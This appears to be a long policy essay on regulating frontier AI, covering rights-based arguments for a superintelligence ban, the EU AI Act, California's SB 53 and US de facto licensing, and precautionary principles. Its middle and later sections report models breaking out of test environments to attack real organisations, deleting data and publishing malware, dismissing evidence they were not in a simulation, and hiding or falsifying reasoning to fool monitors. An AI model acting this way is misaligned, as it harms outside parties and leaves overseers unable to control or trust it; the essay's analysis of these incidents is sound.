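A company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone on Earth to whatever risk it carries, and most people have not agreed to that risk. The company could not compensate the victims if the machine killed everyone.

The company could try to pay everyone beforehand. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% and people would accept it for an average of $10,000 each. Paying eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, most of the world economy's annual output. Some people would refuse at any price, and under a strict rights view, the company could not overrule them.

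The remaining option is to allow risks below some threshold. If Ball's estimate of 0.01% is right, superintelligence would add about as much to each person's risk of death as a year of traffic does for an American. Someone who accepts the risk from driving might accept that, although drivers impose similar risks on one another and get the benefits of driving in return. Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is at least a thousand times higher, and a libertarian could not plausibly defend a threshold that allowed it. If Hinton is right, a ban would protect people's rights as a law against shooting into a crowd does.

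A rights theory also treats the harm of delay differently from Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy. Under a rights theory, a company violates a person's rights by killing them, but not by failing to invent a cure. Patients could still object that a ban forcibly prevents them from buying a treatment that somebody wants to develop. This objection is stronger if the ban also restricts narrow medical AI.

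The same rights limit how governments may enforce a ban. Inspecting a company's data centre resembles inspecting a dangerous factory, but bombing it could kill cleaners and neighbours who had no part in the project. Nozick held that rights forbid sacrificing innocent people, even to prevent more rights violations by others. In a footnote, he left open whether rights give way when the alternative is "catastrophic moral horror". Extinction would be the clearest case, but anyone relying on that exception would need strong evidence that the particular data centre was about to cause it. Nozick's theory therefore supports a ban on developing superintelligence more strongly than it supports some of the force that Yudkowsky would allow to enforce it.

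### Monitoring chips and monitoring people

Prohibitionists reply that they could enforce a ban without a Panopticon. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor only groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and few private citizens own anything like that. Inspectors could count the chips and measure how much computation the chips performed without watching anyone's home. This would intrude far less than Hughes's plan to monitor computer networks or the tags in Bostrom's story.

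In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar doubts that the controls could stay narrow. He argues that developers could also train a dangerous AI on ordinary processors, so governments would eventually have to police all computation. He expects them to ban encryption too, since encryption could hide a forbidden program.

Today this is an exaggeration, because ordinary processors are far too slow to be practical for training a leading model. But the trend supports him. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds every year, then in about two and a half years one H100 will do what 16 do now. An H100 costs about as much as a car, so the rules would begin to reach small businesses and hobbyists. A few years later they might reach gaming computers.

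Governments could slow this trend by restricting research into better algorithms, as MIRI proposes, but that would limit what people may write and publish. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy let officials keep producing such weapons without public scrutiny. A ban on AI research would invite the same complaint, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the suppressed research was really dangerous.

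How much a ban restricts liberty therefore depends on how long it must last. For a few years, governments could concentrate on large data centres and a small number of companies. Over several decades, they would probably have to choose between searching ordinary computers and letting the ban fail. With an expiry date, legislators would have to make that choice openly. They might still keep the enforcement powers, and the date would worry prohibitionists, who want the ban to last until superintelligence is safe.

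### Concentrated power without a ban

Power could become concentrated even if AI is left unrestricted. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people and still could not watch everyone. Bostrom's Panopticon would be affordable because AI would do nearly all the watching. More capable AI could also replace soldiers and officials, whose refusal to obey has helped to bring down dictators. A ban on superintelligence would not remove this danger, since existing AI can analyse recordings, but it would prevent rulers from using the most powerful AI in these ways.

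The American government has already shown how much it wants such tools. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that in February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic, and any business that used its products, from government contracts after the company refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance and certain autonomous weapons. A private company restrained the state, which supports the libertarian preference for keeping technology in private hands. But the case also shows how hard a government can press a company that depends on its customers, and another developer could supply the tools that Anthropic withheld.

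A race could even produce the world government that Thiel fears. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could, in theory, impose on everyone else the control needed to survive black balls. The first country to build a superintelligence it can control might become that superpower without a treaty. If the makers could not control the superintelligence, they would have no more freedom than anyone else.

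Libertarians would rather have many competing developers, and open-weight models help by giving ordinary people AI nearly as good as the best on sale. This works while the models are not very dangerous. If a model let any small group make a plague, distributing that model widely would create the first vulnerability in Bostrom's table, and frightened voters might then demand the surveillance that libertarians wanted to avoid.

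A ban with exemptions can also concentrate power. In IEET's *Open the Future*, a reply to Joy, the futurist Jamais Cascio warns that restricting transformative technologies to a powerful elite would be a tragic mistake, because secret programmes escape public oversight. A treaty that stopped companies but let armies continue would make this mistake. MIRI's draft would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, so the United States and China would enforce the ban without gaining the technology themselves. Their governments would still hold unusual power over other countries, whose citizens could not vote them out.

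## Whether rules can keep pace with AI

Since 2023, legislators in Europe and the United States have been passing, delaying and rewriting laws on AI. Opponents of early regulation expected such laws to address the wrong dangers, while supporters expected later laws to come too late to control AI. These are the two halves of Collingridge's dilemma, and there is now some evidence about both.

### Europe's early start

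The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and contained almost no rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks. Negotiators added such rules in 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

The strictest provisions of the EU's AI Act are prohibitions. Since February 2025, it has been illegal in the EU to sell or use AI for eight purposes, including building face-recognition databases from photographs collected indiscriminately online and, with a few exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work.

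A company that develops a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission says these developers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model. They do not need its permission to release one. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

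The Act's most detailed requirements concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Companies were due to comply from August 2026. That July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards for compliance were late, and countries were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the requirements. Legislators also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, because one strict rule did not suit every kind of business.

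The same regulation added bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Legislators kept the original eight bans, so there are now ten, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Europe's early AI rules were only partly wrong. The detailed requirements came before anyone could apply them, and the first draft left out the most important kind of model. The bans have lasted better because they forbid certain acts against other people, whatever technology is used. But they may also have lasted because, like the bans on human cloning, they forbid things that few people wanted to do.

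The ban on sexual images suggests that late rules can still be useful. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images from its AI tool, Grok, appeared there. The ban became law six months later, too late to protect the people in those images. It can still restrain products already on sale, because a company breaks the law if its system foreseeably makes such images and it has not installed reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers can catch up with a harm that happens to one person at a time, because new safeguards protect people who have not yet been harmed.

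### California's veto and second attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed a lighter law, SB 53, exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations |
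| Before training | Write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely | No specific duty |
| Before release | Withhold the model if it poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm | Publish a report on the model and its risks |
| While using a model internally | Follow the safety plan | Send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk |
| After a serious incident | Report it within 72 hours | Report it within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
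| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | None |

SB 53 also requires these large developers to publish a general plan for managing catastrophic risks, and protects employees who report dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it selected models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's V3 model, released three months later, gave his objection some support, because training it took only about a thirtieth of the computation in the bill's threshold. SB 53, enacted a year after the veto, has the same threshold and so did not solve the problem.

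Dean Ball, who debated Max Tegmark on who should bear the burden of proof, opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53. He argues that lawmakers who act before they understand a danger have to guess what will matter, and that companies organise themselves around that guess and keep devoting money and attention to it after the real problem turns out to be something else. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball objected that SB 1047 regulated models instead of what people did with them, and could make developers responsible for other people's misuse. This would have affected developers of open-weight models most, because they lose control of a model once people download it. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose their safety practices, so officials can learn about the technology without choosing a technical solution. In August 2025 Ball praised its drafters for their restraint and respect for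 technical reality.

Lawmakers also had more evidence by then. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that at the end of 2024 the best model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks of up to 41 minutes. A year later the figure was almost three hours.

The events of 2026 fit Ball's argument less well. The most alarming incidents that year happened while companies were testing models, often before release. SB 1047 would have required precautions from the start of training, and its reporting rule covered some cases in which a model acted on its own. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, so it probably did not require companies to report models that broke into other firms' computers. SB 1047 might have worked badly in other ways, but it was better designed for incidents like these than SB 53 is.

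Other states have moved towards regulating development. New York adopted a law similar to SB 53 in December 2025. In Illinois, development itself can trigger duties under a state law, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary.

### From overriding the states to licensing in practice

In 2025 Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year halt to the enforcement of most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Neither measure required anything of developers. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

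Six months later the same administration was deciding which models Americans could use. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security explained that the order could not lawfully have created one without a basis in statute, and predicted that the courts would immediately block any permit system without that basis.

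Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw both models by using export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic could not restore the models until 1 July.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had a new model ready, GPT-5.6, and confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release it only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from the case that the government was not singling out Anthropic.

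In early August the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for advanced models but kept the text secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also concluded that the result was licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about the framework. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys reported by the *Financial Times* and cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The new Congress could try to replace the secret framework with a public law, though Trump could veto it.

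Federal policy still formally requires nothing of a developer, but a company with a leading model may have to submit it and wait, without knowing what it must show. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst kind of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. It also suggests that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of AI.

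Even so, the June intervention is evidence against the claim that late action is useless. The government removed Fable 5 from the market three days after its launch, which it could do because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The episode should also worry supporters of permissionless innovation, because the government's decision not to write rules in advance did not spare developers from regulation. When a model frightened officials, they used a power designed for something else, with no published standard for companies to meet.

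### What people learned from the break-ins

Thierer and Bailey expect people to make AI safe by releasing it, finding its faults and correcting them. Some serious faults came to light in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

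In each of these tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic added a fourth case in September, and the British government found another in a test of its own.

| Model | What it did | Who found it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems in January 2026, after failing to abort its task | Anthropic, in August |
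| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Anthropic, in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library, from which 15 outside systems installed it | Anthropic, in July |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped on realising that they were real | Anthropic, in July |
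| Claude Mythos 5, in a British test | Took unauthorised actions on the internet, to which testers had deliberately connected it | UK AI Security Institute, which reported it on 4 August |

The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and the company learned of the break-ins only by searching its records later. Its first search missed the January case. Staff found it about seven months after it happened, while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. By then Anthropic had trained several more powerful models. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

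Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence to the contrary and had been reckless in pursuit of their task. In one experiment, researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that it might do real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

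Some of this is trial and error working as it should. Nobody reported a death, Anthropic notified the organisations affected, and it now tests for this kind of behaviour before release. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models wrote that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

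However, Anthropic's safety tests had not warned it of misalignment this serious. When the company tried several monitors on the old records, those that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The faulty reasoning that caused the error also partly hid it, which can make it harder for a company to notice such errors and learn from them.

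People also have to act on what they notice. Huxiu reports that outside security experts found that OpenAI's staff had seen unusual communications during testing in May, two months before the company's disclosure, but had let training continue.

The European Commission learned of the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which told it before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained its powers to investigate on 2 August. It sent its first formal questions to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it was still asking the two companies how many incidents there had been and what each had changed.

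The Act may not apply to the tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's commentary describes this as a structural gap, since the models that escaped were in testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, thinks that the Act may cover some models that companies never release. The duty to notify the Commission during development fits that reading, but the question is open. Legislators had finished products in mind when they began in 2021 and did not foresee that problems would start in the laboratory, which is the kind of mistake Ball predicts.

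The Commission's staff is also small for the task. Its AI Office had 145 employees in July, of whom 38 worked on safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to the journalist Joana Soares in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

### How fast the models are improving

The time available for learning depends on how quickly the models change. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026, and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company made the kind of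 progress in one year that would previously have taken about two.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI that helps with the research, though it was very unsure of that figure. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

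The main estimate is also uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. The estimate covers only one company. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

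Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The fear is reasonable, since a faster race would leave less time for safety work. But withholding the details leaves legislators relying on one evaluator's judgement of data that one company chose to share. Outside review is still valuable. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research.

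The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace has not changed. Even METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. A law that applies only once a model is on sale would leave regulators relying on the same outdated evidence.

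### Collingridge's dilemma after three years of AI law

With AI, part of the early ignorance that worried Collingridge has depended on who holds the information. Anthropic had records of the January break-in for seven months before anyone there read them, and the public still cannot see most of the evidence behind METR's estimate. A government that waits to know more may not learn it in time. Disclosure and reporting duties can reveal the information sooner, and they are useful even if lawmakers have misjudged the danger. This is the strongest part of Ball's case for SB 53, although the law would do more if it covered loss of control that injures nobody.

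AI models have stayed controllable for longer than the dilemma suggests, but only when companies keep them on their own computers. If open-weight models stay about three months behind the best public ones, as Raschka calculated, a government that withdraws a dangerous model has about three months before people can download something similar. A late rule can work within that period, but afterward the government would be trying to police every downloaded copy.

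Legislatures rarely move so quickly. The EU needed eight months to amend the AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 until the changes took effect, and that was fast for a law of this kind. In the same time, at the rate METR estimated, Anthropic's models made about 15 months of progress by the earlier standard. Early rules are therefore most likely to stay useful if they set lasting aims, such as keeping control of a model during testing, and let officials revise the technical details without a new law. That would follow Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable, but it would also give more discretion to the kind of agency that public-choice economists distrust.

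It would also still depend on errors being small enough to correct. Overlooking a break-in for seven months was tolerable because the model had reached only a few organisations' computers.

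## What each principle says about one decision on powerful AI

The next mistake could involve a much stronger model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

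More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates told Axios that the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Unnamed sources can't show how many employees share this fear, but the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer make that fear more credible.

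A company in this position has four main options:

- release the model;
- keep it for internal use;
- submit it to a licensing body that can refuse permission;
- stop training stronger models.

Employees were debating whether to keep the models internal and whether to train new ones. Hughes and Tegmark would favour licensing. The company can combine these options, since if it stops training, it must still decide what to do with the model it already has.

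### How the companies responded

OpenAI's spokesperson replied to Mills that new safety rules might delay some of its models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model is not safe merely because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might go more slowly or withhold a model even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson promised to stop training stronger models.

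Both companies had faced similar choices in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. That report described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release the model and that the company said it routinely trained exploratory models for internal use.

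### Five tests of a workable principle

A principle that can guide this decision should pass five tests:

1. It gives a verdict on what the company should do.
2. People can reach that verdict on the evidence they have now.
3. It does more than restate the user's own probability of disaster.
4. Someone is able to carry it out.
5. The people exposed to the risk could accept it.

The third test matters when decision-makers disagree about the risk. Suppose one of the company's two directors thinks releasing the model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and the other thinks the chance is one in a hundred. If a principle only requires each of them to act on their own estimate, they will disagree as much as before. Probability should still matter, but the principle should also give them something else to reason from.

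The fifth test, consent, requires only that people could reasonably accept the decision, because no company could ask everyone on Earth for permission. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) discusses Petrenko and McArthur's argument that people may play Russian roulette with their own lives but never with someone else's, however small the chance of death and however large the gain.

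### If the company must prove safety

Under the strong precautionary principle, the company must show that the model is safe before anyone may use it. It can't show this for a model that misleads its monitors, because the model may have passed a test only by recognising that it was being tested. The company is therefore not allowed to release it. Both directors could reach this verdict, since neither can prove that the model is safe.

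The principle is harder to apply to internal use, which also endangers outsiders. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Strictly applied, the principle would stop the company from running the model even to test its safety, so the company could never prove the model safe. Sunstein's objection also applies, because a halt might leave hospitals with software flaws that the model could have found.

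Outsiders would also struggle to impose the rule. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that the International Court of Justice has declined to hold that a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. The company could adopt the rule voluntarily, but that would not bind its competitors. Most people exposed to the model could probably accept the rule, though patients waiting for new treatments might not.

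Joy's relinquishment would require the company to stop training stronger models. Its implications for an existing model are less clear. The company could delete the model, but the researchers would still know how they made it.

Relinquishment also requires people to decide which knowledge is too dangerous to pursue. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. According to Mills, rapid advances in reasoning have also made the strongest models harder to control. The company can't easily give up the dangerous ability and keep the mathematics. The director who puts the risk at one in a million would see no reason to give up either, so in practice the decision depends on the estimate of the risk.

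One company can stop training by itself, but that does little good if the others continue. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

### The conflict inside the proactionary principle

Max More wrote the proactionary principle for people deciding whether to develop or deploy a technology, as well as for those who want to restrict it, so the company can apply it before any regulator becomes involved. Because the principle presumes freedom to innovate, employees who want to hold the model back must justify doing so.

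Triage puts known and proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones. Cancer and insecure software are known threats that the model might help to reduce, while human extinction caused by AI is hypothetical, so this favours release. Putting immediate threats ahead of distant ones also favours release, because patients are dying now.

But part of the danger is already real. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. A stronger model might do such things as soon as the company released it. Triage can therefore support precautions against hacking, even if it gives the risk of extinction a low priority.

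More's instruction to prefer the measure with the highest expected value provides reasons both for and against acting on the risk of extinction, because it gives priority to threats that are irreversible but also to those that are more certain.

Suppose that holding the model back for six months would slow medical research and cost 50,000 lives, but that safety work during those months would halve the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, the directors' estimates lead to opposite decisions:

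| Risk of extinction if released now | Average deaths that the delay prevents | Deaths that the delay causes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4,000 | 50,000 | Release |
| One in a hundred | 40 million | 50,000 | Delay |

The two choices are equally good when the risk is one in 80,000. Even a risk of one in 10,000, Dean Ball's rough estimate for an AI takeover, would favour the delay if it applied to this one release. But More's requirement of a "significant" probability could still rule out the delay before anyone did this calculation.

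More does not resolve the conflict, because he lists immediacy before expected value and irreversibility without explaining whether an earlier criterion always takes priority. If it does, preventing a minor illness today comes before preventing extinction in ten years, which he almost certainly did not intend. If it doesn't, the directors have to weight the criteria themselves and will probably choose weights that suit their forecasts.

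More's principle also calls for a decision process open to everyone affected. The public learned about this debate from unnamed employees, so the companies fell well short of that. Greater openness would make the decision easier to accept, but More would not require the people exposed to agree to it.

### Inspection or a partial release

Hughes would give the decision to an international agency. The directors could keep disagreeing about the risk as long as both accepted the agency's ruling. The public would also have more reason to trust independent inspectors than a company with a product to sell.

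But the inspectors would need a standard for how much risk to accept. Hughes recalls that before the first atomic bomb test, physicists worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton suggested that losing the war to the Nazis would be better than accepting a risk of three in a million or more. Hughes asks whether that is the right limit, but does not answer. The physicists eventually calculated that the atmosphere would not burn. Nobody can yet do such a calculation for a model that might deceive its makers. Hughes expected that building a moral code into an AI would work about as well as moral education does on people, and suggested adding failsafes.

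The agency he wanted does not exist. The United States has licensing in practice but no published standard. Investors and executives there said they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, warned that developers might game any benchmarks in the rules. A model that recognises tests might game them without its developer's help. Some developers do want stronger rules. In June, Dario Amodei called for binding regulation and wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

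Selective restraint is easier to carry out. A company withholds the dangerous capabilities, releases the rest and gives defenders a head start. In September OpenAI announced a broad release of Astra but planned to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Companies could also keep their strongest models internal and sell narrower products for science, mathematics and business. Both directors could support limits on hacking, because there is good evidence that models can hack.

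These limits work best against dangerous users and do much less if the model is out of control, because it can break into other computers without being told to. Keeping the model inside the company does not remove that danger, and Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that researchers consider internal testing and use risky too. The company would also decide who benefits, while people with no access to the model would still bear some of the risk.

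| Principle | Verdict | Enough evidence? | More than a probability? | Can someone carry it out? | Could those exposed accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong precautionary principle | No release, but it also blocks safety testing | Yes | Yes | Each company, for its own models | Mostly, though patients may object |
| Relinquishment | Stop training, but unclear about the existing model | No, people have not agreed what to give up | Barely | One company can stop, but others may continue | Partly |
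| Proactionary principle | None, because its priorities conflict | Partly | No | Yes, if the company chooses the weights | Doubtful |
| Hughes's regulation | Submit the model to an agency | No, inspectors have no standard | Yes | Not yet | Probably |
| Selective restraint | Release a limited version or keep the model internal | For hacking, but not for loss of control | Partly | Yes | Partly, since the company decides who benefits |

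A company can apply selective restraint immediately, but outsiders have to trust the company's judgement. They would have more reason to trust Hughes's agency, which no government has created.

### Attempts to combine the principles

Thierer starts from a presumption of freedom but makes an exception for extreme harms. His earlier list of the properties of such harms was ambiguous and joined them with "or". In the R Street Institute interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he joined them with "and", reserving precaution for harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If a harm must have all five properties, even the director who sees a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction would have to release the model, because the harm is not highly probable.

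OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a conditional halt two days before the Axios report. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, developers would agree not to cross common limits until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea. One measurement would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies could use it to compare their progress, but a model that predicts text well could still be deceptive. The industry would still have to agree on the milestone. Pachocki thought AI might bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

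In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on preparing to regulate. They recommend hiring experts, auditing companies, requiring them to report risks, and protecting whistleblowers. Some rules could take effect automatically when a stated condition is met. Whistleblower protection would help here because employees might then take their evidence to officials as well as reporters.

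This plan covers how governments should prepare, but not what a company should do with a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if serious risks to public safety appear. Some politicians thought it was already not enough. After the Axios report, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

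The most complete proposal is the one by Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar. They want each society to debate and adopt a standard form of argument for precaution. In their suggested version, precaution is required if five premises hold:

1. The technology is meant to provide a benefit and can do so.
2. It is scientifically plausible that the technology would cause a particular harm.
3. The harm is significant.
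4. There is no morally acceptable situation in which the potential victims, if informed, would consent to the risk.
5. If the harm happened, the benefit would not make up for it.

Society must then use any practicable alternative that provides the benefit without imposing a risk on people who have not consented. If there is none, it may allow the technology with satisfactory safeguards. If there are no such safeguards, it must ban the technology until new evidence justifies reconsidering the ban. The principle starts with the benefit, which More would approve of, and allows a ban, which Joy would approve of, though only as a last resort.

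The second premise also changes the argument over the burden of proof. In 2001 Ireland asked an international tribunal to act against British plans to release nuclear waste into the Irish Sea. Most of the judges found too little proof of serious harm, but two thought the precautionary principle put the burden on Britain. Under the proposed scheme, both countries would give evidence on whether the waste could plausibly cause serious harm, and neither would have to prove how likely that harm was. For an AI model, employees and executives could give the same kind of evidence using the company's test records.

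### Testing the combined principle

Releasing the model would bring benefits, so the first premise holds. The second premise clearly holds for large-scale hacking, because weaker models have already broken into companies. The premise is more disputed for extinction, though many researchers can describe how it might happen. Either harm would be serious.

The premise about consent is harder to judge. A dying patient might accept a risk of extinction for the chance of a cure, and Bostrom's calculations suggest that this could be reasonable. But that patient can't consent for everyone else, so the premise holds if everyone exposed must agree. The last premise also holds, because no cure could make up for the death of everyone it was meant to help.

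The company must therefore look for an alternative to release. Weaker models and narrower products could provide some of the benefits, so it should offer those first.

It then has to repeat the argument for internal use, because the break-ins happened during tests. Testing the strong model has no full alternative, because only experiments on it can show whether people can control it. The company could keep testing on computers with no outside connection, with monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen. Using the model every day for coding would be harder to justify, because weaker models can do much of that work.

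No weaker system can provide all the benefits of a stronger one, so whether to train further depends on safeguards. Mills reports that researchers have not found a technical way to control the most advanced models. Until they do, the company should not train stronger ones.

This verdict is more precise than any the five original principles produced, and it depends less on the directors' forecasts. Both could agree that a disaster is plausible, and under the fifth premise, they would judge the benefit as if the disaster had happened, without estimating its probability. But they would disagree again about which safeguards were satisfactory. The more optimistic director might accept a monitor that catches most dangerous actions, while the other might accept none that exists today.

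The scheme takes better account of people exposed to the risk than the original principles do, because one of its criteria is whether they would consent. But Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar do not treat consent as an absolute requirement. They point out that societies allow road traffic, which kills people who never agreed to the danger, because safer roads would make travel slower and more expensive. A society could make a similar choice about AI after a public debate, though it would also be choosing for people in other countries.

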